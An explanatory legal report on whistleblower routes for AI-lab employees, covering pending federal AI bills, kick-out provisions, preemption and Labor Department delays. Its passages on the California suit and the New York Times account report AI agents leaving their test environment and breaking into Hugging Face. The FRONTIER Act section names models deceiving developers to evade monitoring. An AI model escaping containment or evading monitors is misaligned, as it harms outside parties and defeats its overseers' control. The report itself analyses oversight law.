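# Legal routes for AI-lab employees to report safety concerns when regulators cannot act

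## What an employee's safety report needs from the law

An employee of an AI developer who thinks the company's work endangers the public can report it to a government agency. American whistleblower law developed around such reports. A worker tells an agency about a breach, the agency investigates, and a separate rule forbids the employer from punishing the worker for speaking. This system depends on an agency that can act. If the agency is slow, has too few members, lacks authority over the danger or is unwilling to use the authority it has, the employee has to turn to a court, a state law that lets workers sue on their own, an attorney general, Congress or the press.

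The problem is most pressing at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a computing threshold set by statute. Their staff see test results and security lapses before outsiders do, but they have no single federal whistleblower law to rely on.

### Action on the danger and protection from punishment

The law handles safety complaints and retaliation claims separately, though someone who reports a danger may want to make both. A safety complaint asks an authority to act on a danger or on a breach of a safety rule. A retaliation claim alleges that an employer punished a worker for reporting. A protected disclosure is a report whose content, recipient and good faith meet a statute's conditions for protecting the worker from retaliation. A report that does not meet those conditions may still be accurate and lead an agency to act, but the statute will not protect the person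 who made it.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, they had warned inside the company about new model designs that could speed up capabilities and make the systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation. If Korbak sued for retaliation and won everything he asked for, he would get his job back and receive his lost pay. OpenAI would still be as free as before to build the designs he had warned about, because the court would not have ruled on them. The trial would have been about motive: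 who messaged whom on the app Signal, which policy forbade it, and whether the company enforced that policy against people who had not complained.

It works the other way round as well. An agency could stop the work and leave all three unemployed.

Retaliation law serves safety indirectly, by keeping reports coming. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI answered in a memo from an unnamed research leader, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026): "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Such disputes are hard to settle from outside. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article in favour of stronger federal protection, cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks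 of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with her firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The article argues that almost no one could prove retaliation on such facts. The same facts also fit the company's account, which is why a retaliation claim can take so long and depend on so little evidence.

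### How a case gets to court

Suppose a developer fires a tester after she reports weak monitoring, and the statute that protects her sends retaliation claims to the Labor Department. Under the exhaustion rule, she must use the agency's procedure before she goes to court, and a judge will normally dismiss a suit she files too early. A kick-out provision softens this rule by letting her take the complaint to court once the agency has missed a set deadline. That deadline would be 180 days under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that was still pending in November 2026 according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the court decides the case de novo, it decides afresh, without deference to the agency's findings, including any from an unfinished investigation.

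A private right of action lets a person sue under a statute without a government body bringing the case. A kick-out provision in effect grants the same right after a waiting period. If a statute contains neither, only the government can enforce it, and an employee cannot sue under it even with conclusive proof of a breach.

A quorum is the minimum number of members a board or commission needs to decide cases. A department with a single head doesn't need a quorum, but it can lose its investigators, which may affect a complainant in much the same way.

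Interim relief is a temporary order that a court makes before it decides the case. It would mean reinstatement for the fired tester while the case runs and, for the danger she reported, an injunction, such as one that halts a test or delays a release. Litigation can take years and developers release new models every few months, so a final judgment about a particular model may come after people have stopped using it. In one attempt to restrain development itself, Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

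### Four ways a regulator fails to act

The simplest failure is delay by an agency that has the authority and staff to act. Kick-out provisions address delay, but in whistleblower statutes they normally let the employee take only the retaliation claim to court, while the safety complaint stays with the agency. An employee who wants the agency to act on the danger needs a court order compelling it to decide. Such an order ordinarily doesn't dictate what the decision must be.

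An agency may also lack the members or staff to decide cases. The National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes over employees' right to act together about their working conditions, lacked its three-member quorum for most of 2025. According to Pierson-Scheinberg's *Top Five Labor Law Developments Of 2025*, many cases stalled until two new members took office on 7 January 2026. New York had tried to fill the gap with a law that let its state board take over private-sector disputes when the federal board failed to assert jurisdiction, including when it lacked a quorum. A federal district court permanently blocked that law, ruling that federal labor law displaces it, according to The National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for July 2026* (2026).

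After the Supreme Court's decision of June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove agency officials, a Texas federal court held the labor board members' protection from removal unconstitutional. A president who can dismiss members at will could again leave a board with too few members to decide cases lawfully. Ordering such a board to act faster would do little good. A kick-out provision works better because it lets an employee go to court once a deadline passes, even if the agency has no one to handle the case. A state law with a private right of action lets the employee sue without going to the agency at all.

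For AI, the most awkward reason a regulator cannot act is that no law yet forbids the danger. The agency then has nothing to enforce, and the worker's report may not count as a protected disclosure. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the site OnLabor, points out that existing protections generally cover only employees who report violations of law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only for government workers. State laws mostly require a legal violation too; Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, may help at publicly traded companies if the disclosure involves securities fraud or a breach of securities rules, according to two whistleblower lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems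 as Technology Grows* (2026). To use that law, a tester worried about a model's behaviour would have to present the concern as one that affects shareholders.

Faster procedure does not close a gap in the law, because a court that hears the case afresh applies the same law the agency did. A statute that makes the danger itself reportable can help. The pending federal bill would do this, and California's SB 53 already does in part, for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Some dangers may also fall under older, more general law, such as public nuisance, which would make a suit over the danger itself possible. Congress and the public can hear a concern even when no law has been violated, although a worker who goes to them may have less protection. Voluntary promises do not fill the gap. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed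 an accord with President Donald Trump that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, but a company that ignored it would not, by that alone, have broken a law an agency could enforce.

Finally, an agency may have the power, members and time to act, but decline to. Enforcers in the United States have wide freedom to choose their cases, and political leadership affects their choices. Earlier that September, Lau and colleagues report, Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax", and federal agencies under him may well give such complaints a low priority. A private right of action is the most direct answer because it lets the employee sue without any official's consent. Without that right, the employee can try a different official.

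Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, did act, suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which the company's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the complaint relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which is specific to AI. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations. Bonta opened his formal investigation in September, after the attack. An employee could have brought him evidence earlier but could not have forced him to act on it.

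### What employees at the AI companies ran into

Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI. That may reflect how the company behaves, or only how many of its staff have been willing to talk.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. Seven of the signatories gave their names, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at the company he was listed under. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

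The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous process through which staff could reach the company's board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. Until one existed, they wrote, employees should remain free to report their concerns to the public. This is close to an exhaustion rule, which requires employees to use the official channel first, with a sensible exception for when no such channel exists. The week before, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee, but it included many of the company's own board members, so it was not the independent body the signatories wanted. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* presents the committee as an attempt to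 meet safety concerns on the company's own terms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the thirteen, had already risked losing his equity to remain free to criticize OpenAI. When he left in 2024, the company made his vested equity, worth about $1.7 million according to Gantt and nearly $2 million according to Sayidali and colleagues, conditional on a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused to sign. Press coverage led OpenAI to back down, but the next employee can't count on publicity. His case also fits neither of the two legal claims very well, because OpenAI was using his equity to deter future criticism rather than to punish a past report. A law that forbids only retaliation for past disclosures could fail to cover that.

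In the third case, warnings reached the right people but changed nothing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints a New York Times report of 29 September 2026. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees say no extra security measures followed. Two employees also said that staff had raised such concerns for months, and that managers dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly.

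The Times saw the messages, so the exchange itself is fairly well supported. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from workers the paper does not name, and the Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Pusateri said that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting safety issues and had slowed some development, and he conceded "a need to move faster". His reply, as the paper reports it, did not address the e-mails. The existence of internal channels also does not show how well they work. Patrick Wardle, an outside security analyst, said that his team's report of a serious ChatGPT flaw stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted the company's security chief and friends who worked there. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the team $500.

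The Times account does not mention the two employees going to an agency or OpenAI punishing them for the e-mails. On those facts, even the best anti-retaliation statute would have given them no claim to take to court. They needed help within weeks from someone outside the company with the power to inspect or halt a test. If they had written to an agency on 1 April 2026, under a law that let them take safety complaints to court after 180 days, they would have had to wait until 28 September, more than two months after the attack.

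## The pending federal AI bills: complain to the Labor Department, sue after 180 days

The 180-day wait comes from the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the main federal proposal to protect people who report dangers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025, according to The Legal 500. Two other Republicans and three Democrats cosponsored it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, on the same day with the same operative provisions.

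The bill covers only retaliation claims. It would not give an agency new power to address the danger a worker reported, or require any agency to investigate it.

### Who and what the bill covers

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Contractors were in the text from the start. The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. It sets no computing threshold or minimum revenue, so it would cover a ten-person start-up or a hospital that uses AI, as well as a frontier developer.

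The payment test leaves a gap. Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to test a model, one of the firm's testers reports a danger to Congress, and the developer presses the firm to drop her. The firm is her employer under the bill because it pays her, but the developer arguably is not.

Her report has to concern an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. This covers badly guarded model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because in that case the agents got out and broke into another company. A warning about poor monitoring would have to qualify as a report of an AI violation, unless the poor monitoring also made it possible for an outsider to obtain the model.

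An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or regulation during the development, deployment or use of AI, but a breach of state law alone does not count. The definition also includes failing to respond appropriately when AI creates a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. This second part makes the bill useful for AI because it protects workers who report something that no law forbids. It covers development and internal use, so workers can report before a release.

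An employer could still argue that a report falls outside the bill's wording. The two OpenAI employees who warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests had identified a specific lapse. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired had warned that new designs could make future systems harder to control, and a company would probably call that danger speculative. Because the bill covers a failure to respond to a danger, a tester who reports a problem on the day she finds it may not yet have a failure to report. She needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct qualifies, which protects her if she gets the facts wrong, but it is less clear that this would protect her if she reports a danger without any failure.

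### Which recipients the bill protects

Outside the company, a worker can go to the U.S. attorney general, the appropriate regulatory official, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she can tell her supervisor or anyone else working there who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. She can use any of these channels without first reporting internally. The bill also protects her if she testifies or helps in an official investigation.

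The Senate bill does not limit "regulatory or law enforcement agency" to federal bodies, so a report to a state attorney general should qualify. It is less clear whether a report to a foreign regulator would.

The bill's list of recipients omits journalists, outside researchers and the public, so it would not give the signatories of the 2024 open letter the freedom they wanted to go public when no adequate official process exists. It also omits colleagues without authority over the problem. In the dispute at OpenAI, a researcher's warning to a manager could be a protected disclosure, but a Signal message to a fellow researcher about the same danger probably could not.

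The disclosure must also be a "lawful act", so an employer could concede that the recipient was proper and still argue that the worker broke the law by taking the documents she handed over.

### Testing the 180-day clock

To sue her employer in federal court, a worker has to show that the Secretary of Labor issued no "final decision" within 180 days after she filed her complaint. The employer can still block the suit by showing that the worker's bad faith caused the delay.

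The bill does not define a final decision, but it sends complaints through the procedure in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the whistleblower law for airline workers. Under that law, investigators issue findings, and either side can then object and ask for a hearing. Findings are probably not final while they are still open to objection. On that reading, a tester who loses before the investigators on day 90 and requests a hearing can still sue on day 181 if the department has not finished. If she lets the objection period pass, the findings may become final and prevent her from suing.

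Suppose the department completes the whole process and the Secretary rules against her on day 179. Because there is a final decision within 180 days, she cannot sue in the district court. She can ask a federal appeals court to review the ruling under the airline procedure, but that court works from the department's record and has no jury. This may not happen often, because the department would have to finish both an investigation and a hearing in under six months. But the kick-out provision protects workers only against delay, so a hostile department can keep a worker out of district court by ruling against her on time.

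It is less clear whether the tester can still sue if the department rules against her on day 200. Read literally, the bill requires only that the Secretary missed the 180-day deadline, so she could argue that a later ruling doesn't take away her right to sue. Her employer would reply that she has had her hearing and cannot have another. Because the bill doesn't resolve this, a careful lawyer would file soon after day 180 instead of waiting for the department's ruling.

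The bad-faith exception makes sense because a worker who expects to lose has a reason to stall. The phrase "no showing" suggests that the employer has to prove the bad faith. Ignoring an investigator's requests for months might count as bad faith, but asking for an extension because of illness or pausing for settlement talks should not.

In court, either side can demand a jury. The bill does not use the words "de novo", but the court should still decide the case afresh, because the worker brings a new action against her employer rather than asking the judge to review the department's work. The burden of proof is a bigger worry. For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the same rule as for airline workers. The worker needs to show only that her report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her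 anyway. The bill's provisions on district court actions do not repeat this rule. A judge might well apply it there too, but an employer could argue that the worker gave up the easier test by leaving the agency.

Before day 180, the worker depends almost entirely on the department. The bill grants relief to a worker who is "prevailing" and has no provision of its own for interim relief. The airline procedure helps somewhat, because the department can order reinstatement as soon as its investigators find for the worker, even while the employer contests the finding. But this doesn't help when the investigators fail to act, which is the situation the kick-out provision is for. If the department does nothing, she spends six months without her job or pay, and the bill gives her no way to ask a judge for either.

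### Time limits, money and waivers

Three time limits apply to the lawsuit. The worker cannot sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the facts behind her claim, and in no case more than ten years after the retaliation. Read literally, the claim ends when either of the first two limits runs out, so the ten-year limit would never matter. A court could give it some effect by letting her use whichever of the first two ends later, up to ten years. Most people know at once that they have lost their job, so for them the safe figure is three years.

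A worker must first complain to the Labor Department, and none of these limits applies to that complaint. The bill sets no deadline for it, but the airline statute's 90-day limit would presumably apply. A worker who had read only about the six-year limit and took four months to find a lawyer could miss that deadline and lose her claim.

If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. The doubling matters most to people who can't find other work. A researcher with a salary of $400,000 who is unemployed for a year would get $800,000 in doubled back pay. If a rival hired her after a month at the same salary, and the court made the usual deduction for new earnings, she would get about $67,000, which is a trivial sum for a large developer. Researchers also hold much of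 their wealth in equity, and the bill does not specify whether cancelled shares count as back pay, which is doubled, or as ordinary damages. The bill includes no fine for the employer and no reward for the worker.

The court or the Secretary can also order "any other appropriate remedy with respect to the violation". The violation is the retaliation, so the phrase does not let a judge halt the test or delay the release that the worker complained about.

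Under the bill, no contract or company policy could take these rights away, and an agreement forcing a worker into arbitration first would be unenforceable. The lifelong promise that OpenAI asked of Daniel Kokotajlo could not have stopped him from taking his concerns to Congress and suing if the company punished him for it. But the bill would not have freed him to criticize OpenAI in a newspaper, because the ban on waivers covers only the rights the bill creates, and that is not one of them.

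### Three other federal proposals

Three other texts address the same problem, but only the AI Whistleblower Protection Act clearly both lets employees go to court and protects reports of dangers that break no law.

| Proposal | Where a punished worker goes | When she can sue | Reports of dangerous but lawful conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Labor Department, then federal district court | After 180 days without a final decision | Protected if the employer failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
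| Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | Not given in the official summary | Not given in the official summary | Not protected |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Nowhere: it has no retaliation clause | Never | Not protected, although the Commerce Department could act on some of these dangers |
| Senate amendment 6115 to the defense bill | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Its rules for frontier developers, in sections 111 to 113, cover disclosure, outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, section 113 would protect employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal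 AI law". The remedies match those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, including double back pay. The summary gives no forum or deadline, so the draft may differ from that Act on both.

Section 111 of the draft makes limiting protection to violations of law less of a step back. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A company that broke its plan would then be breaking federal law, and a worker could report that under section 113. She would have no protection for reporting that the plan was weak, or for reporting a danger that nobody had thought to include. Warnings from people inside the company matter most for new dangers, which a plan written the year before is least likely to mention.

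In July Obernolte introduced the draft's safety provisions, but not Section 113, as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill does not prohibit retaliation or give workers a right to sue. It would instead require a new under secretary in the Commerce Department to set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including employees, could report a "critical safety incident". State attorneys general who opted in would also receive the reports.

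This channel has two weaknesses for an employee who wants to warn of a risk. First, the official must review every report from a developer but only "may review" one from the public, so a worker whose report went unread would have little basis for a lawsuit. Second, the channel covers only incidents that have already happened: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control over a model, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, or actual catastrophic harm. Weak monitoring that has not yet led to any of these doesn't count. A separate channel would take reports on catastrophic risks themselves, but only from large developers.

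The FRONTIER Act, however, would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company had broken no law. The other proposals lack this power. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, fast enough to stop a test, and could last up to 45 days. The threshold is high, since a catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident of certain kinds would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The decision would also rest with the secretary alone, because the bill makes these orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

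The two approaches would work better together. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one had occurred. A developer that hid an incident would be violating federal law, so the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an employee who exposed it. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed private auditors and give them access to staff, and an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. An employee might reasonably think the auditor the best person to tell, but that report might not be protected, because an auditor is not a government agency and it is debatable whether one counts as someone "working for the employer."

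Amendment 6115 is the hardest to assess because its forum, deadline and scope are unconfirmed. Its terms may differ from those of S. 1792 even if both cover the same subject. The amendment would help a tester at a commercial lab much less if it used a different deadline or protected only reports about defense systems.

### What federal preemption would do to state rights to sue

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. On this ground, a court blocked New York's attempt to stand in for the National Labor Relations Board. Congress can write preemption into a statute, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no such clause, so a worker in a state with a better law should still be able to use the state law.

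Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft, by contrast, would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and lists whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that labor groups, AI safety advocates and civil society organizations criticized the preemption.

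This would have left a California employee worse off. SB 53 lets her sue directly, and it protects reports of some catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken. Under the draft, she could have lost that right and received section 113 instead, which provides double back pay but protects only reports of federal violations. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal standards. Trahan's office presented this as a safeguard, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". State enforcement is a safeguard for the public, but it would not replace a worker's own right to sue.

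She would have kept some protections, because the draft preserved labor and workplace laws that apply to all employers, along with remedies that courts have developed without a statute. General state whistleblower laws would have survived, but most protect only workers who report a violation of law.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A state law against punishing employees for speaking up would not require a developer to disclose anything, submit to an audit or report an incident, so on a natural reading employees could still sue for retaliation under state law. A developer might argue that an employee's protected report to a state agency counts as incident reporting, but the bill's definition covers reporting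 "by a developer", and an employee who reports without the company's knowledge is not the developer.

The clause could still weaken such rights. If it stopped California from enforcing its disclosure and incident-reporting rules, an employee could no longer cite a breach of them as the violation she had reported. She could still sue, but over fewer violations. How many fewer depends partly on the meaning of "new", which might exclude obligations that states had already imposed when the federal law took effect, or might include any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause also drops the three-year limit, so it has no expiry date.

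Trahan has since been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would preempt only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Such a rule would make federal law a minimum, so a federal law that gives employees no right to sue would not preempt a state law that lets them sue directly.

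The comparison would become harder if Congress added a retaliation clause to the bill. Suppose the federal clause doubled back pay but covered only reports of violations of law, while a state's clause also covered reports of dangers that broke no law but provided damages that were not doubled. Each would be stricter in one respect. Unless the statute clearly required a provision-by-provision comparison, a developer could spend the first year of a case arguing over which law was stricter.

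### Where the bills stood at the start of December 2026

In late September Grassley tried to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote as long as no senator objects. The attempt failed, and The Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November. The article doesn't name an objector or give a reason. A senator might object to a bill's substance, want to amend it, or be engaged in an unrelated dispute, so the failed attempt reveals little about how many senators oppose the protections. Even if the Senate had passed the bill, the House would still have had to act. Obernolte's version had gone to the House Committee on Education and Workforce.

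The annual defense bill offered another route to passage, because Congress nearly always passes it, but filing an amendment to it means little by itself. The Congressional Record for 23 June 2026 includes amendments to the Senate defense bill with numbers up to 6019, which the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it had received them but not yet taken them up. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. An amendment written for the Senate floor would still have needed the Senate to approve it or negotiators to add it themselves.

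On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because the two chambers had not agreed on a common text and were still disputing total spending and Iran. Even a provision that both chambers support may not survive. The House and Senate versions both contained measures to let the armed forces repair their own equipment, but the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major repair reforms would make the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. By 1 December, the best-supported AI addition was a set of limits on chip exports, which the leaders of both parties in the House backed, as Lau and colleagues report. It was still unconfirmed whether the final bill would include whistleblower protection.

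The FRONTIER Act was further from passage. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to reunite the pieces of the original draft in one package, with a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Eleven of those pieces had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but the FRONTIER Act fell under the Energy and Commerce Committee. A December vote looks unlikely because the bill's own sponsor has not accepted a rewrite of it.

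S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as will any amendment to a defense bill that Congress has not passed. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them under new numbers, and the committees would start over. The Great American AI Act is a draft with no formal status, so it cannot lapse.

The next Congress may be friendlier to the bill. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to write and advance AI bills. Grassley will lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee, but half of his bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats. The bill would still need some Republican votes, because ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60, and a president willing to sign it.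 In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies. That scepticism may matter less for Grassley's bill than for the FRONTIER Act, because a ban on retaliation burdens companies much less than audits do.

A new law would probably come too late for the three researchers OpenAI fired. The bill has no clause applying it to earlier retaliation, and American courts do not normally apply a statute to past conduct unless Congress clearly tells them to.

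## Existing whistleblower laws that let a worker leave a slow agency for court

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would reuse a procedure that the Labor Department has run since 2002 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees of publicly traded companies can complain to the department about retaliation, and go to federal court if they have no final decision after 180 days. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 also lets employees go to court after 180 days without a final decision, and it provides double back pay, as the AI bill would. Experience under these laws is the best guide to how the AI bill's 180-day rule would work.

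Some AI workers can already use these laws. According to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart*, Sarbanes-Oxley covers public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors, so it should cover American staff of Google DeepMind through its parent, Alphabet. It is less likely to cover employees of a privately held developer. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the law to employees of private firms that do contract work for public companies, but lower courts have read that decision narrowly. The money-laundering law applies regardless of who owns the company. It also protects reports of sanctions violations, so an employee who discovers that her company is selling model access to a sanctioned buyer could rely on it. Neither law protects an employee who reports only that a model is dangerous.

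### A complaint's path through the Labor Department

If a publicly traded developer fires a researcher after she tells her manager that the company has misled investors about how it monitors its models, she has 180 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation as well as workplace hazards. Her case then follows the procedure for airline whistleblowers, whose steps are described in the department's rule for money-laundering cases, in the Federal Register (2025).

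OSHA has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it orders the company to reinstate the worker and pay her. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a Labor Department official who takes evidence much as a trial judge would. An objection suspends the order to pay but not the order to reinstate. The judge must hold the hearing "expeditiously" but has no fixed deadline. The losing side can petition the Administrative Review Board, whose members the secretary of labor appoints, and the department's final order is due within 120 days after the hearing ends. The department's regulations generally treat the hearing as ending 14 days after the judge's decision, so the time the judge spends writing doesn't count toward the 120 days.

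Those limits add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing itself. A company that contests every step can therefore keep the case going past day 180 even if the department meets all its deadlines. Almost any worker whose employer fights the case can then take it to court, without having to show that the agency has stopped functioning.

The department is usually much slower than this. On 30 September 2025, the whistleblower investigations still open at OSHA were on average 151 days old, two and a half times the 60-day limit. That figure is the average age of unfinished cases under every whistleblower law OSHA enforces, so it isn't the length of a typical Sarbanes-Oxley investigation. Older audits also found delays. Whistleblowers Blog's *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems* describes an audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (OIG) of OSHA's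 Region IX, which included California, where most of the large AI developers are based. The auditors found no misconduct, but 88% of the investigations had run past the statutory limit and 96% lacked at least one required element. In August 2020, the OIG found that OSHA had struggled to finish investigations on time even before the pandemic brought in more complaints.

At the next stage, administrative law judges took a median of 10 months to dispose of a whistleblower case after docketing it in fiscal 2025, according to the Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Quarterly Report on Case Inventory for 4th Quarter FY 2025*. That figure includes settlements and withdrawals, so a worker who goes through a full hearing will probably wait longer. The Administrative Review Board averaged 8.84 months per appeal in the same year, according to the Department of Labor.

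Together, these figures suggest that a case that goes through all three stages takes about two years. This estimate is rough because it adds an average age, a median and an average duration. Even so, a researcher who stayed to the end would wait roughly four times as long as the law requires before she may go to court.

### Fewer investigators and a growing queue

The delays could get worse because OSHA's whistleblower programme has fewer staff and more cases. It had the equivalent of 145 full-time staff in 2023 and has 114 in 2026. OSHA's budget papers give both 141 and 114 for 2025, so the date of the fall is unclear. OSHA docketed 3,352 cases in fiscal 2025, up from an average of 3,027 a year from 2018 to 2023, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers.

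In 2025, OSHA sent special teams to work through old cases, cut the backlog of the oldest ones by 24% and brought the average age of open investigations down from more than 180 days. But it completed 3,245 investigations that year and plans only 2,574 for 2026, when its target for the average age of open cases is 260 days. OSHA may do better than that, since it easily beat its 2025 target of 300 days, but the target shows that the agency considers an average well over 180 days acceptable.

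Evidence on delays at the hearing stage is mixed. The Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Quarterly Report on Case Inventory for 1st Quarter FY 2026* gives a median of 8 months for whistleblower cases closed in the last three months of 2025, two months less than the year before. This is weak evidence of progress because the quarter included a long government shutdown and only 59 closed cases. At the end of December, 467 whistleblower cases were pending, and 15 had waited more than a year for a decision after the record closed, up from five a year earlier.

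These judges also hear injury claims from civilian contractors on military bases overseas, and nearly 15,000 of those claims were pending at the end of fiscal 2025. The Department of Labor expects the judges to close 500 whistleblower and other general cases in fiscal 2027, down from 631 in 2025, and projects that "pendency" for this group will rise from 14 months to 22. These figures match the number of pending cases divided by the number closed per year, so they measure how long the queue would take to clear, and an individual worker's wait may differ. The Review Board's queue is also growing. The Board received 94 appeals in 2025 and closed 73, and it expects to average up to 12 months per appeal.

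The administration's 2027 budget would also leave OSHA with only workplace safety complaints and move the other 24 whistleblower laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. According to the White House budget, the office would take over most of OSHA's whistleblower functions, along with some duties towards veterans and disabled workers at federal contractors. OSHA would give up 38 of its 114 whistleblower staff, roughly in proportion to the complaints it would lose, since about 30% arise under the laws that would move.

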